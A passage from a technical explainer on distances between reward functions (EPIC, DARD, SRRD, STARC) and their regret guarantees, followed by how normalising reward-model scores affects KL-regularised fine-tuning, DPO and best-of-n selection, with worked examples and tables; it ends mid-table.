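Researchers now use EPIC in larger tasks, with mixed results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward code for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how a policy trained on that reward behaves. On ten manipulation tasks, the best rewards had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four movement tasks, the distance was between 0.3 and 0.45 for the best rewards and 0.74 for random ones.

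Revising the code generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. On the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better benchmark score either, with rank correlations of −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks.

This study is good evidence that, among rewards that are already reasonable, EPIC does little to predict which one will train the better policy. It doesn't refute the maze result, because it measured only the best reward from each round, so the really bad ones, which EPIC separates most easily, were mostly absent. It also took its coverage only from a competent policy, and in the maze that distribution missed Mirage completely.

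Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, used EPIC to evaluate reward models that score how well an image matches a written goal. Without using true rewards, they trained the models to reflect known features of a task, such as the symmetry between a pole leaning left and one leaning right. The EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 in the best case and from 0.34 to 0.31 in the weakest, and policies also learned faster. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses the EPIC distance as an objective in training a visual reward model.

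### EPIC for chat rewards

Gleave and colleagues do not work out what EPIC becomes for chat, so the following is a derivation from their definition. A chat episode ends after the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, so the term for steps that start in the next state is zero. The last term is a constant, which the correlation ignores. This leaves

$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[r(x,Y)\big].$$

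This subtracts from each score the average score of answers to the same prompt, then correlates the results across all prompts and answers. It requires one change to EPIC, which draws actions from the same distribution in every state. Here the answers $Y$ have to come from a distribution that depends on the prompt, since an explanation of why the sky is blue doesn't answer a request for a poem.

Suppose one reward model scores three explanations of the blue sky 2, 1 and 0 and three poems 7, 6 and 5, while a second model scores the explanations 6, 5 and 4 and the poems 1, 0 and −1. The correlation between the raw scores is −0.81. After subtracting each prompt's mean score, both models give 1, 0 and −1 for each prompt, so the distance is 0, as it should be for two rewards that differ only by a per-prompt shift. If the second model ranked the poems in reverse order, the correlation between the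 centred scores would be 0 and the distance 0.71.

Centring would not solve the problem of coverage. An optimal policy always gives the top-scoring answer. If only one in a million sampled answers is that one, $K$ is at least a million and the regret bound is useless in practice. A chat reward model could have the same flaw as Mirage and give an absurdly high score to some strange text that nobody sampled.

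EPIC appears to be rarely used directly on chat reward models. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like EPIC for datasets that include the true rewards, which chat data usually lack. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a true reward, one could still measure the distances between many learned rewards and trust the larger clusters more, since several methods arrived at similar results.

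For language models, this agreement may be misleading. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models by their scores for answers to a single prompt, which asks for the greatest thing ever in one word. It uses Kendall's τ, which rises with the share of answer pairs that two models put in the same order. With only one prompt, a per-prompt shift in scores can't affect the result, but τ also ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward models appear to inherit peculiar biases from their base language models, so a cluster of similar reward models may reflect a shared base model rather than the truth.

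*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies how much expected true reward is lost by aligning a model to an imperfect reward instead of the true one. This loss is the counterpart of regret for chat models.

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure the error directly, but they still have to decide which differences count. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward used to train a language model to be less toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. They named their error measure after STARC, a family of reward distances developed after EPIC, but calculated it as the squared error left after fitting one scale and one shift to all the scores. This measure would count a separate shift for each prompt as an error, although comparisons within prompts could never reveal it. That may be reasonable for toxicity,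 because their reward depends only on the text of the answer, not the prompt.

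## Reward distances that use the environment's dynamics, from DARD to STARC

EPIC's averages include impossible steps, for which a learned reward gives unreliable values. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of current and next squares, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these moves. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

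One wrong value, even for an impossible step, can distort EPIC's comparison of two rewards. In the example of the robot that earns 4 for going from the hall to the kitchen, suppose a learned reward is exactly right except for one impossible step, in which the robot chooses to stay in the hall but ends up in the kitchen. The true reward for that step is 4 and the learned one is 44. If all rooms and actions are equally likely, the average reward for steps that start in the hall rises from 2 to 12. EPIC subtracts this average from the reward for every step that starts in the hall and adds 0.9 times the average to the reward for every step that ends there. The error of 10 in the average therefore acts like extra shaping that EPIC doesn't remove. Over the four possible moves, the correlation between the two canonical rewards falls from 1 to 0.08 and the distance rises from 0 to 0.68, even though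 the two rewards lead to the same behaviour.

### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which takes its averages over steps that the environment allows, or nearly allows. It needs a transition model $T$, which gives the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. The new canonical form is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S'')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S',A,S'')],$$

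where $S'$ is a state that the robot can reach from $s$ and $S''$ one that it can reach from $s'$. As in EPIC, DARD then converts the correlation between two canonical rewards into a distance.

The first two averages contain only possible steps. With shaping, they cancel the potentials of $s$ and $s'$ but leave $\gamma^2\Phi(S'') - \gamma\Phi(S')$. To cancel this too, the last average has to run from $S'$ to $S''$, a step the robot may not be able to make. Wulfe and colleagues accept the remaining inaccuracy because $S'$ and $S''$ are at least close to each other.

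DARD was tested in two simulations. In one, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm has to reach a target. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, computed on steps taken with random actions. It also shows the return of a policy trained on each reward, measured with the true reward. Higher returns are better, and the figures are averages over five runs.

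| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, but noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression on randomly paired states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
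| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

With the bouncing balls, the ordinary regression reward produced policies as good as any, yet its EPIC distance was 0.690. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on randomly paired states, including impossible steps, the distance fell to 0.014. This is good evidence that the impossible steps caused the large distance. With the arm, EPIC placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward achieved less than half the return. DARD put these two in the right order, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect such a large difference in return.

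Replacing the simulator's dynamics with a learned transition model barely changed most of the distances. The main exception was the arm under expert behaviour, where the preference reward's distance fell from 0.251 to 0.210 because the rewards were very sensitive to small errors in the predicted states.

DARD also works badly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny increments and its reward is the distance to a goal. DARD compares each step with its neighbours, so most of what it measures in these cases is noise in the learned reward. Wulfe and colleagues show this in PointMaze, the same maze in which EPIC did well.

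### When the data lack some steps

DARD can still go wrong if a researcher has only a log of steps and their rewards, not a function that gives a reward for any step. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos note that the usual way to estimate EPIC's averages is to add up the recorded rewards but divide by the number of steps that should be there. Their example has eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, plus random shaping. EPIC should map every shaped version to the same values, and it did when all the steps were present. With about a third of the steps missing, the canonical value of one step had a standard deviation of 2.84 over 1,000 simulations. With 77% missing, it was 7.36.

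Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) has eight terms instead of four. Write $\mu(X,Y)$ for the average reward of steps from $X$ to $Y$, where each can be one state or a set of states. The canonical form is then

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {}& R(s,a,s') - \mu(s,S_2) + \gamma\big[\mu(s',S_1) - \mu(S_3,S_4)\big] \\ &+ \gamma\big[\mu(S_3,S_6) - \mu(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\mu(S_1,S_5) - \mu(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

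$S_1$ and $S_2$ are states that follow $s'$ and $s$, respectively. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all the recorded steps, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow them. $S_5$ and $S_6$ are states that follow $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The terms on the first line work like those in EPIC but leave potentials of $S_1$, $S_2$, $S_3$ and $S_4$, which the second line cancels. Only the averages from $S_3$ to $S_6$ and from $S_4$ to $S_5$ use pairs of states that do not follow one another in the data, though these averages also include some recorded steps.

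The researchers support this design with bounds on how much shaping survives when steps are missing. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. SRRD's bound is half of DARD's only because each bound divides the surviving shaping by $Z$ times the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so both bounds allow the same absolute amount of shaping, $8M/3$. The evidence for preferring SRRD to DARD therefore comes from the experiments.

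Nyanhongo and colleagues drew separate samples from a reward and from a shaped version of it, on a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of the bouncing-balls task. The correct distance between the two rewards is zero, and SRRD needed fewer sampled steps than DARD or EPIC to approach it. When the robot could move only to adjacent squares, the samples always covered less than 10% of all conceivable steps, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards.

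They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a set of behaviour, by learning a reward from the behaviour and finding the known rewards closest to it. Across seven domains and four kinds of reward, SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of 28 cases. In the strategy game StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. The improvement was often only one or two percentage points, particularly when the rewards came from learning algorithms and may have differed by more than potential shaping.

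### STARC in three steps

EPIC, DARD and SRRD aim to remove shaping but can still count S'-redistribution as a difference, although it can't affect the ranking of policies in the environment where it is defined. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignores both. The name stands for standardised reward comparison, and every member of the family works in three steps:

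1. Replace each reward $R$ by a canonical form $c(R)$. The function $c$ has to be linear and may change $R$ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by these changes.
2. Divide the canonical form by its size, $n(c(R))$, to get a standardised reward $s(R)$. If the canonical form is zero everywhere, which means all policies are equally good, leave it at zero.
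3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, $d(R_1,R_2) = m(s(R_1), s(R_2))$.

The size $n$ is a norm, a measure of the length of a list of numbers. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the $L_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value. The measure $m$ can be any norm of the difference, or another metric that stays within constant factors of a norm. Two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling, so a STARC distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree.

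The most practical canonical form is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). A researcher picks any policy $\pi$ and keeps it fixed. If $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy, then

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

This shapes the reward with its own value function as the potential, then averages over the next states. If an engineer has already shaped the reward with a potential $\Phi$, each state's value is lower by $\Phi(s)$, so that shaping cancels. The averaging removes any S'-redistribution.

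In the two rooms, let $\pi$ choose between staying and changing rooms by a coin toss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values satisfy

$$V(\text{hall}) = 2 + 0.45\,[V(\text{hall}) + V(\text{kitchen})], \qquad V(\text{kitchen}) = 0.45\,[V(\text{hall}) + V(\text{kitchen})],$$

and the solution is 11 for the hall and 9 for the kitchen.

| Move | Reward | Plus 0.9 × value of next room | Minus value of current room | Canonical form | Divided by its $L_2$ norm, 2.01 |
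|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall → hall | 0 | 9.9 | 11 | −1.1 | −0.55 |
| Hall → kitchen | 4 | 8.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen → hall | 0 | 9.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen → kitchen | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

These canonical values match EPIC's because the robot can get from either room to either room in one step and the coin toss makes all four moves equally likely. For the learned reward that was wrong about one impossible step, however, VAL never uses the 44, so that reward has the same canonical form as the true one and the distance is 0 instead of 0.68.

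If the robot instead earns 4 for staying in the kitchen, the canonical form again matches EPIC's. Dividing both canonical forms by their norms gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.66 between this reward and the original, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to estimating $V^\pi$ because direct comparison was meant to avoid long calculations with policies, and evaluating a policy can take about as long as finding a good one. Skalse and colleagues need a neural network to approximate the values in a large environment. But the policy stays fixed and can choose actions at random, and the researcher needs only sampled steps from the environment, not its transition probabilities.

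### Rewards as directions

A reward for the two rooms consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of room, action and next room. Averaging over the next rooms leaves four numbers, one for each action in each room. Shaping can set one number per room to any value, so removing its effect leaves two. In general, a reward has $|S||A||S|$ numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions, but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions affect the ranking of policies.

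We can therefore plot the rewards for the two rooms as points, with the canonical value of changing rooms in the hall as the first coordinate and in the kitchen as the second. The original reward is at (1.1, 0.9), and its doubled version is at (2.2, 1.8), further out in the same direction. The reward for staying in the kitchen is at (0.9, −2.9). Dividing by the norm moves every reward onto a circle around the origin, so only its direction matters. The angle between the original and the kitchen reward is 112°, and the distance of 1.66 is the length of the straight line between their points on the circle.

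In larger environments, the circle becomes a high-dimensional sphere, or a different closed surface if the norm isn't $L_2$. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a STARC distance that ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 for perpendicular rewards, so almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

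The angle also explains why the distance is related to regret. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, and we can treat the weights as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a solid shape with flat faces in the same number of dimensions, $|S|(|A|-1)$. Each reward determines the direction in this shape along which return rises fastest. If these directions are nearly the same for two rewards, a change of policy that increases return under one can't decrease it much under the other.

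### Soundness and completeness

Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R_1$ and the learned reward $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues consider every change from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that looks acceptable under the learned reward, so that $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$. They compare the loss in true return with the most there is to lose, which is the gap between the best and worst policies. A distance $d$ is *sound* if some constant $U$ satisfies

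$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for all rewards and all such changes. It is *complete* if some positive constant $L$ guarantees, for any two rewards, at least one such change with

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2),$$

and if the distance is zero whenever both rewards are indifferent between all policies. With a sound distance, a small value is enough for low regret, and with a complete one, low regret in the worst case requires a small value.

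Suppose the robot starts in the hall, the true reward is the original one, and the learned reward is positive only for staying in the kitchen. A policy that always changes rooms has a true return of 21, the highest possible, and a policy that never leaves the hall has a true return of 0, the lowest. Both have a learned return of 0, so the learned reward gives no reason to avoid switching from the first policy to the second, even though the switch lowers the true return from 21 to 0.

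All STARC distances are sound and complete. Soundness holds mainly because, if two standardised rewards disagree by at most $\varepsilon$ about the return of any policy, a policy change that doesn't lower return under one can lower it by at most $2\varepsilon$ under the other. To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues find two policies that have equal return under the learned reward and lie on opposite sides of a small ball inside the region that represents all policies. The wider the angle between the rewards, the more these two policies differ in true return.

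Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. To see why, let $W$ be the largest share of the available true return that an acceptable-looking change can lose. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ both have the two properties, then

$$L_1 d_1 \le W \le U_2 d_2, \qquad L_2 d_2 \le W \le U_1 d_1,$$

so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$, and $d_2$ is at most $U_1/L_2$ times $d_1$. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no measure should improve substantially on theirs.

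The constants can be large, though, so a sound distance can still be small for a dangerous reward, much as EPIC's was for Mirage. Suppose a single prompt has 10,000 possible answers, half worth 1 and half worth −1, and a learned reward is exactly right except that it gives one bad answer a score of 1.1. An optimal policy for the learned reward always gives this bad answer, so it gets the lowest possible true reward. Yet the $L_2$ norm of the true reward is 100, so the STARC distance is only about 2.1/100, or 0.02. The theorem still holds, with a $U$ of at least 48. With the $L_\infty$ norm, the distance would be 2, the maximum, because that norm depends only on the largest disagreement.

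### Objections to EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to all changes that look acceptable under the learned reward. But the bound is proportional to the overall size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that it should be proportional to the reward at stake, because a reward can be huge and still leave little to gain or lose by choosing well. They prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

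For example, suppose a player pulls a left or a right lever, and a fair coin then decides between a prize of 100 and a loss of 100. The true reward adds 1 for pulling the left lever, while the learned reward adds 1 for pulling the right one. The lever doesn't affect the coin, so the player controls only that 1, and a player who follows the learned reward always pulls the wrong lever. But the four combinations of lever and coin have almost the same values under both rewards, so the rewards' correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005. Gleave and colleagues' bound is still correct, but it allows a loss of at least 16 when pulling the wrong lever loses only 1. A STARC distance first averages over the coin, which makes the two rewards exact opposites.

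EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that always rank policies the same way. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, both rewards are zero except when the robot takes one particular action in one particular state. The first reward is then 1 if the robot stays in that state and a small positive number if it moves to a second state, and the second reward swaps these values. Under both, a policy is better the more often it takes that action in that state, whatever the transition probabilities. But neither shaping nor scaling turns one reward into the other, so EPIC treats them as different and isn't complete either.

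Their main objection to DARD is a counterexample with three states in a circle. Whatever the robot does, it moves from the first state to the second, then to the third and back to the first. Both rewards are zero for all these moves. For impossible moves, one reward gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has a return of zero under both rewards, so the distance between them should be zero. But if every conceivable step counts equally and $\gamma = 0.9$, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

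This example depends on including impossible steps when calculating the correlation, as Skalse and colleagues do in their definition of DARD. In their experiments, Wulfe and colleagues calculated it using steps from actual runs. On the circle, that would leave only zeros, and the correlation would be undefined. The example shows a gap in the definition, but it is weaker evidence of how DARD behaves in ordinary use. A broader concern is that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD. Its last average depends on both $s$ and $s'$, while a potential depends on a single state, so the canonical form may not rank policies in the same order as the original reward.

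EPIC's defenders can reply that it ignores the dynamics on purpose. Suppose the levers are later rigged so that the left one wins 90% of the time and the right one 10%. The left lever now averages 81 under the true reward and 80 under the learned one, while the right lever averages −80 and −79. Both rewards favour the left lever by a wide margin, so the tiny EPIC distance is a better guide here than the STARC distance computed with the fair coin, which could have led someone to reject a good reward.

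Skalse and colleagues answer that a researcher can calculate the distance using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. With the rigged levers, the STARC distance is then zero. This works if the researcher can sample from that environment. A developer who doesn't know where a robot will be used has a reason to prefer EPIC or one of the STARC-like distances that Skalse and colleagues define without using the dynamics, though those STARC-like distances have weaker guarantees.

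### Random environments and a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues combined several canonical forms with different norms to get 223 ways of comparing rewards. They tested these on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. Since two random rewards are nearly always at right angles, they moved from one to the other in 16 small steps to get some pairs close together. For each pair, they calculated the regret of optimising either reward and scoring the result with the other, as a share of the available return.

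With $L_2$ norms throughout, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Comparing the rewards without any canonical form gave 0.618. VAL gave a higher correlation than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and eight of the ten best measures used VAL.

The choice of norm mattered about as much. With normalised rewards, VAL's correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, and it was highest with $L_1$ norms. All these versions are STARC distances and therefore agree up to constant factors, but one can still predict regret better than another. DARD's canonical form reached 0.861 with an $L_1$ norm and a version of $L_1$ that weights each step by its probability, slightly better than VAL with $L_2$. The best measure of all, at 0.876, used a variant of VAL that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it isn't a STARC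 distance. The experiment is good evidence for VAL as a default, but weaker evidence that VAL works because it removes S'-redistribution. Probability weights may have much the same effect as removing it, since they ignore impossible steps and play down unlikely ones.

The second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, using $L_2$ norms, so distances could range from 0 to 2.

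| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the shaped reward should be at distance 0, because it is equivalent to the true reward, and the negative of the true reward should be at 2. Skalse and colleagues suspect that random errors in the estimates always add to the distance, because the formula sums absolute values. Such estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to certify that a reward is safe to optimise, since even a perfect reward may have an estimated distance of 0.9 and the theorems apply only to the exact distance.

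### Small training error and large regret

Researchers can't calculate any of these distances without the true reward. They don't have it when a reward is learned from people, so developers usually check how well the learned reward fits data held back from training. The error on that data can be tiny even if optimising the learned reward leads to very bad outcomes.

Suppose a learned reward is correct on all but one in 10,000 of the steps in the data and is too high by 10 on that one. Its mean squared error is 0.01. A policy trained on this reward may take that step every time, and then the error in the policy's expected reward is 10. This equals $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01}$, because the policy takes the step 10,000 times as often as it occurs in the data.

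*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) contains a lower bound with the same structure for learning a policy from a fixed dataset. For every learning method, there is some true reward that causes, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, a regret of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{N}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains because no candidate reward fits exactly, and $C$ grows as the data cover the relevant behaviour less well. $N$ is the amount of data, $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates. More data of the same kind shrinks the second term but not the first. The bound describes the worst case, and a developer who can make further assumptions about the true reward may do better.

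For chat models, the usual measure of a reward model's fit is accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) suggest that accuracy alone may not predict how far a language model will over-optimise a reward, raising the learned reward while the true reward stops improving or falls. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting the highest-scoring answers also selects for noise that raises the score.

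Accuracy also does not determine how fast training improves the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, there are two reward models with those accuracies where training with the first raises the true reward much more slowly than training with the second, even if the first is more accurate. The slower model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce at the start of training. For example, if two reward models order every pair correctly, but one separates the likely answers by 0.001 and the other by 1, the language model learns much more slowly from the first.

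## Normalising a learned reward before fine-tuning a language model

The gaps between a reward model's scores affect how fast a language model learns. They also affect where training ends up if developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as they usually do. With this penalty, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt still doesn't change the ideal result, but doubling the scores now does. Many developers normalise the scores before training, and one popular method discards gap sizes that the comparisons had determined.

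### The starting model reweighted by the reward

For a single prompt $x$, the KL-regularised objective of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not the sharpness of the raters' choices, for which earlier formulas used the same letter.

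Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which they take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward:

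$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 2 more than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives the better answer with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same share of raters would prefer that answer. If the starting model gave the better answer only 1% of the time, the same gap would raise that to 6.9%.

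### Shifts cancel, but scale does not

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels and the optimal policy stays the same. This is expected because the shift is potential shaping in a one-step task and doesn't change the penalty.

Doubling the rewards raises the probability of the better answer from 0.881 to 0.982. Without the penalty, multiplying the reward by a positive constant would preserve the ranking of all policies, but here doubling the reward leaves the penalty unchanged. The policy depends only on $r/\beta$, so a developer can undo the change by also doubling $\beta$. In practice, developers choose $\beta$ partly by trial and error, which corrects any scale error that is the same for all prompts, but a single $\beta$ can't correct one that varies between prompts.

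Other increasing transformations can change the result more. If the three explanations of the blue sky, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, are equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives the best one 66.5% of the time. Cubing the rewards raises this to 99.9%.

Best-of-$n$ selection avoids the problem. The language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking of the answers matters. With two equally likely answers and $n = 4$, the developer ends up with the better one 93.75% of the time, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or 5. Applying any increasing transformation to the scores gives the same result, even if the transformation differs between prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for this method. The drawback is that the language model must write $n$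 answers to every query. In a dialogue test by Rafailov and colleagues, the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$ lets a developer skip the separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with the loss

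$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the usual reward-model loss, but replaces the reward model's score with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a per-prompt shift, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt. Its first lemma is the familiar result that equivalent rewards produce the same choice probabilities. Its second is that they have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective, so any reward in an equivalence class can be used for fine-tuning. Its theorem adds that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a reward of the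 form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO can therefore represent any set of preferences that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can.

DPO picks the member of each class for which

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1.$$

Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any other reward in the class gives the implicit reward. If two equally likely answers score 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, this constant is 1.43, so the implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same implicit rewards.

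Like the rule that scores must sum to zero, this convention does not make rewards comparable between prompts. An implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, they all get 0, whether they are excellent or terrible. It also depends on how likely the answer was before training. If the better of the two answers had started with a probability of 1% instead of 50%, its implicit reward would be 1.94 instead of 0.57, although the gap between the two rewards would still be 2.

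### Why a harmless shift can slow training down

Developers can't use the solution formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. In ordinary RLHF, they instead sample answers and adjust the model after each batch. The simplest method, policy gradient, moves the parameters for each sampled answer $y$ along $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the answer's reward.

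Take a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of answer A against answer B, currently at zero. The direction is then $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Leaving out the penalty, three versions of the same reward give these updates:

| Scores of A and B | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 102 and 100 | 51 | −50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
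| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average update is the same in every row. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the update directions average to zero, and a term in the score that is the same for every answer doesn't affect the average update. But training estimates that average from a limited number of samples. With scores of 102 and 100, a developer would need about 10,200 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the average update, whereas with scores of 1 and −1, one sample gives exactly the average update.

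Rafailov and colleagues make the same point about the KL-regularised objective. Leaving out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't change the optimum, but it can make the updates so noisy that training becomes unstable. One solution is to train a second network, called a value function, to predict the expected score for each prompt, and then subtract the prediction. This network has to learn all the arbitrary constants, and it can be hard to train. Ouyang and colleagues initialised theirs from the reward model, which probably made training easier. Other researchers have subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which is a rough, single-sample estimate of the expected score.

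In one test, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward at the same KL divergence than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method Ouyang and colleagues used, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from training. The test does not show how much of it comes from noisy updates.

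### What each kind of normalisation removes

The table follows two prompts with two answers each through the common ways of normalising scores.

| Treatment of the scores | First prompt | Second prompt | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 1.01 | 0, 5 | Nothing |
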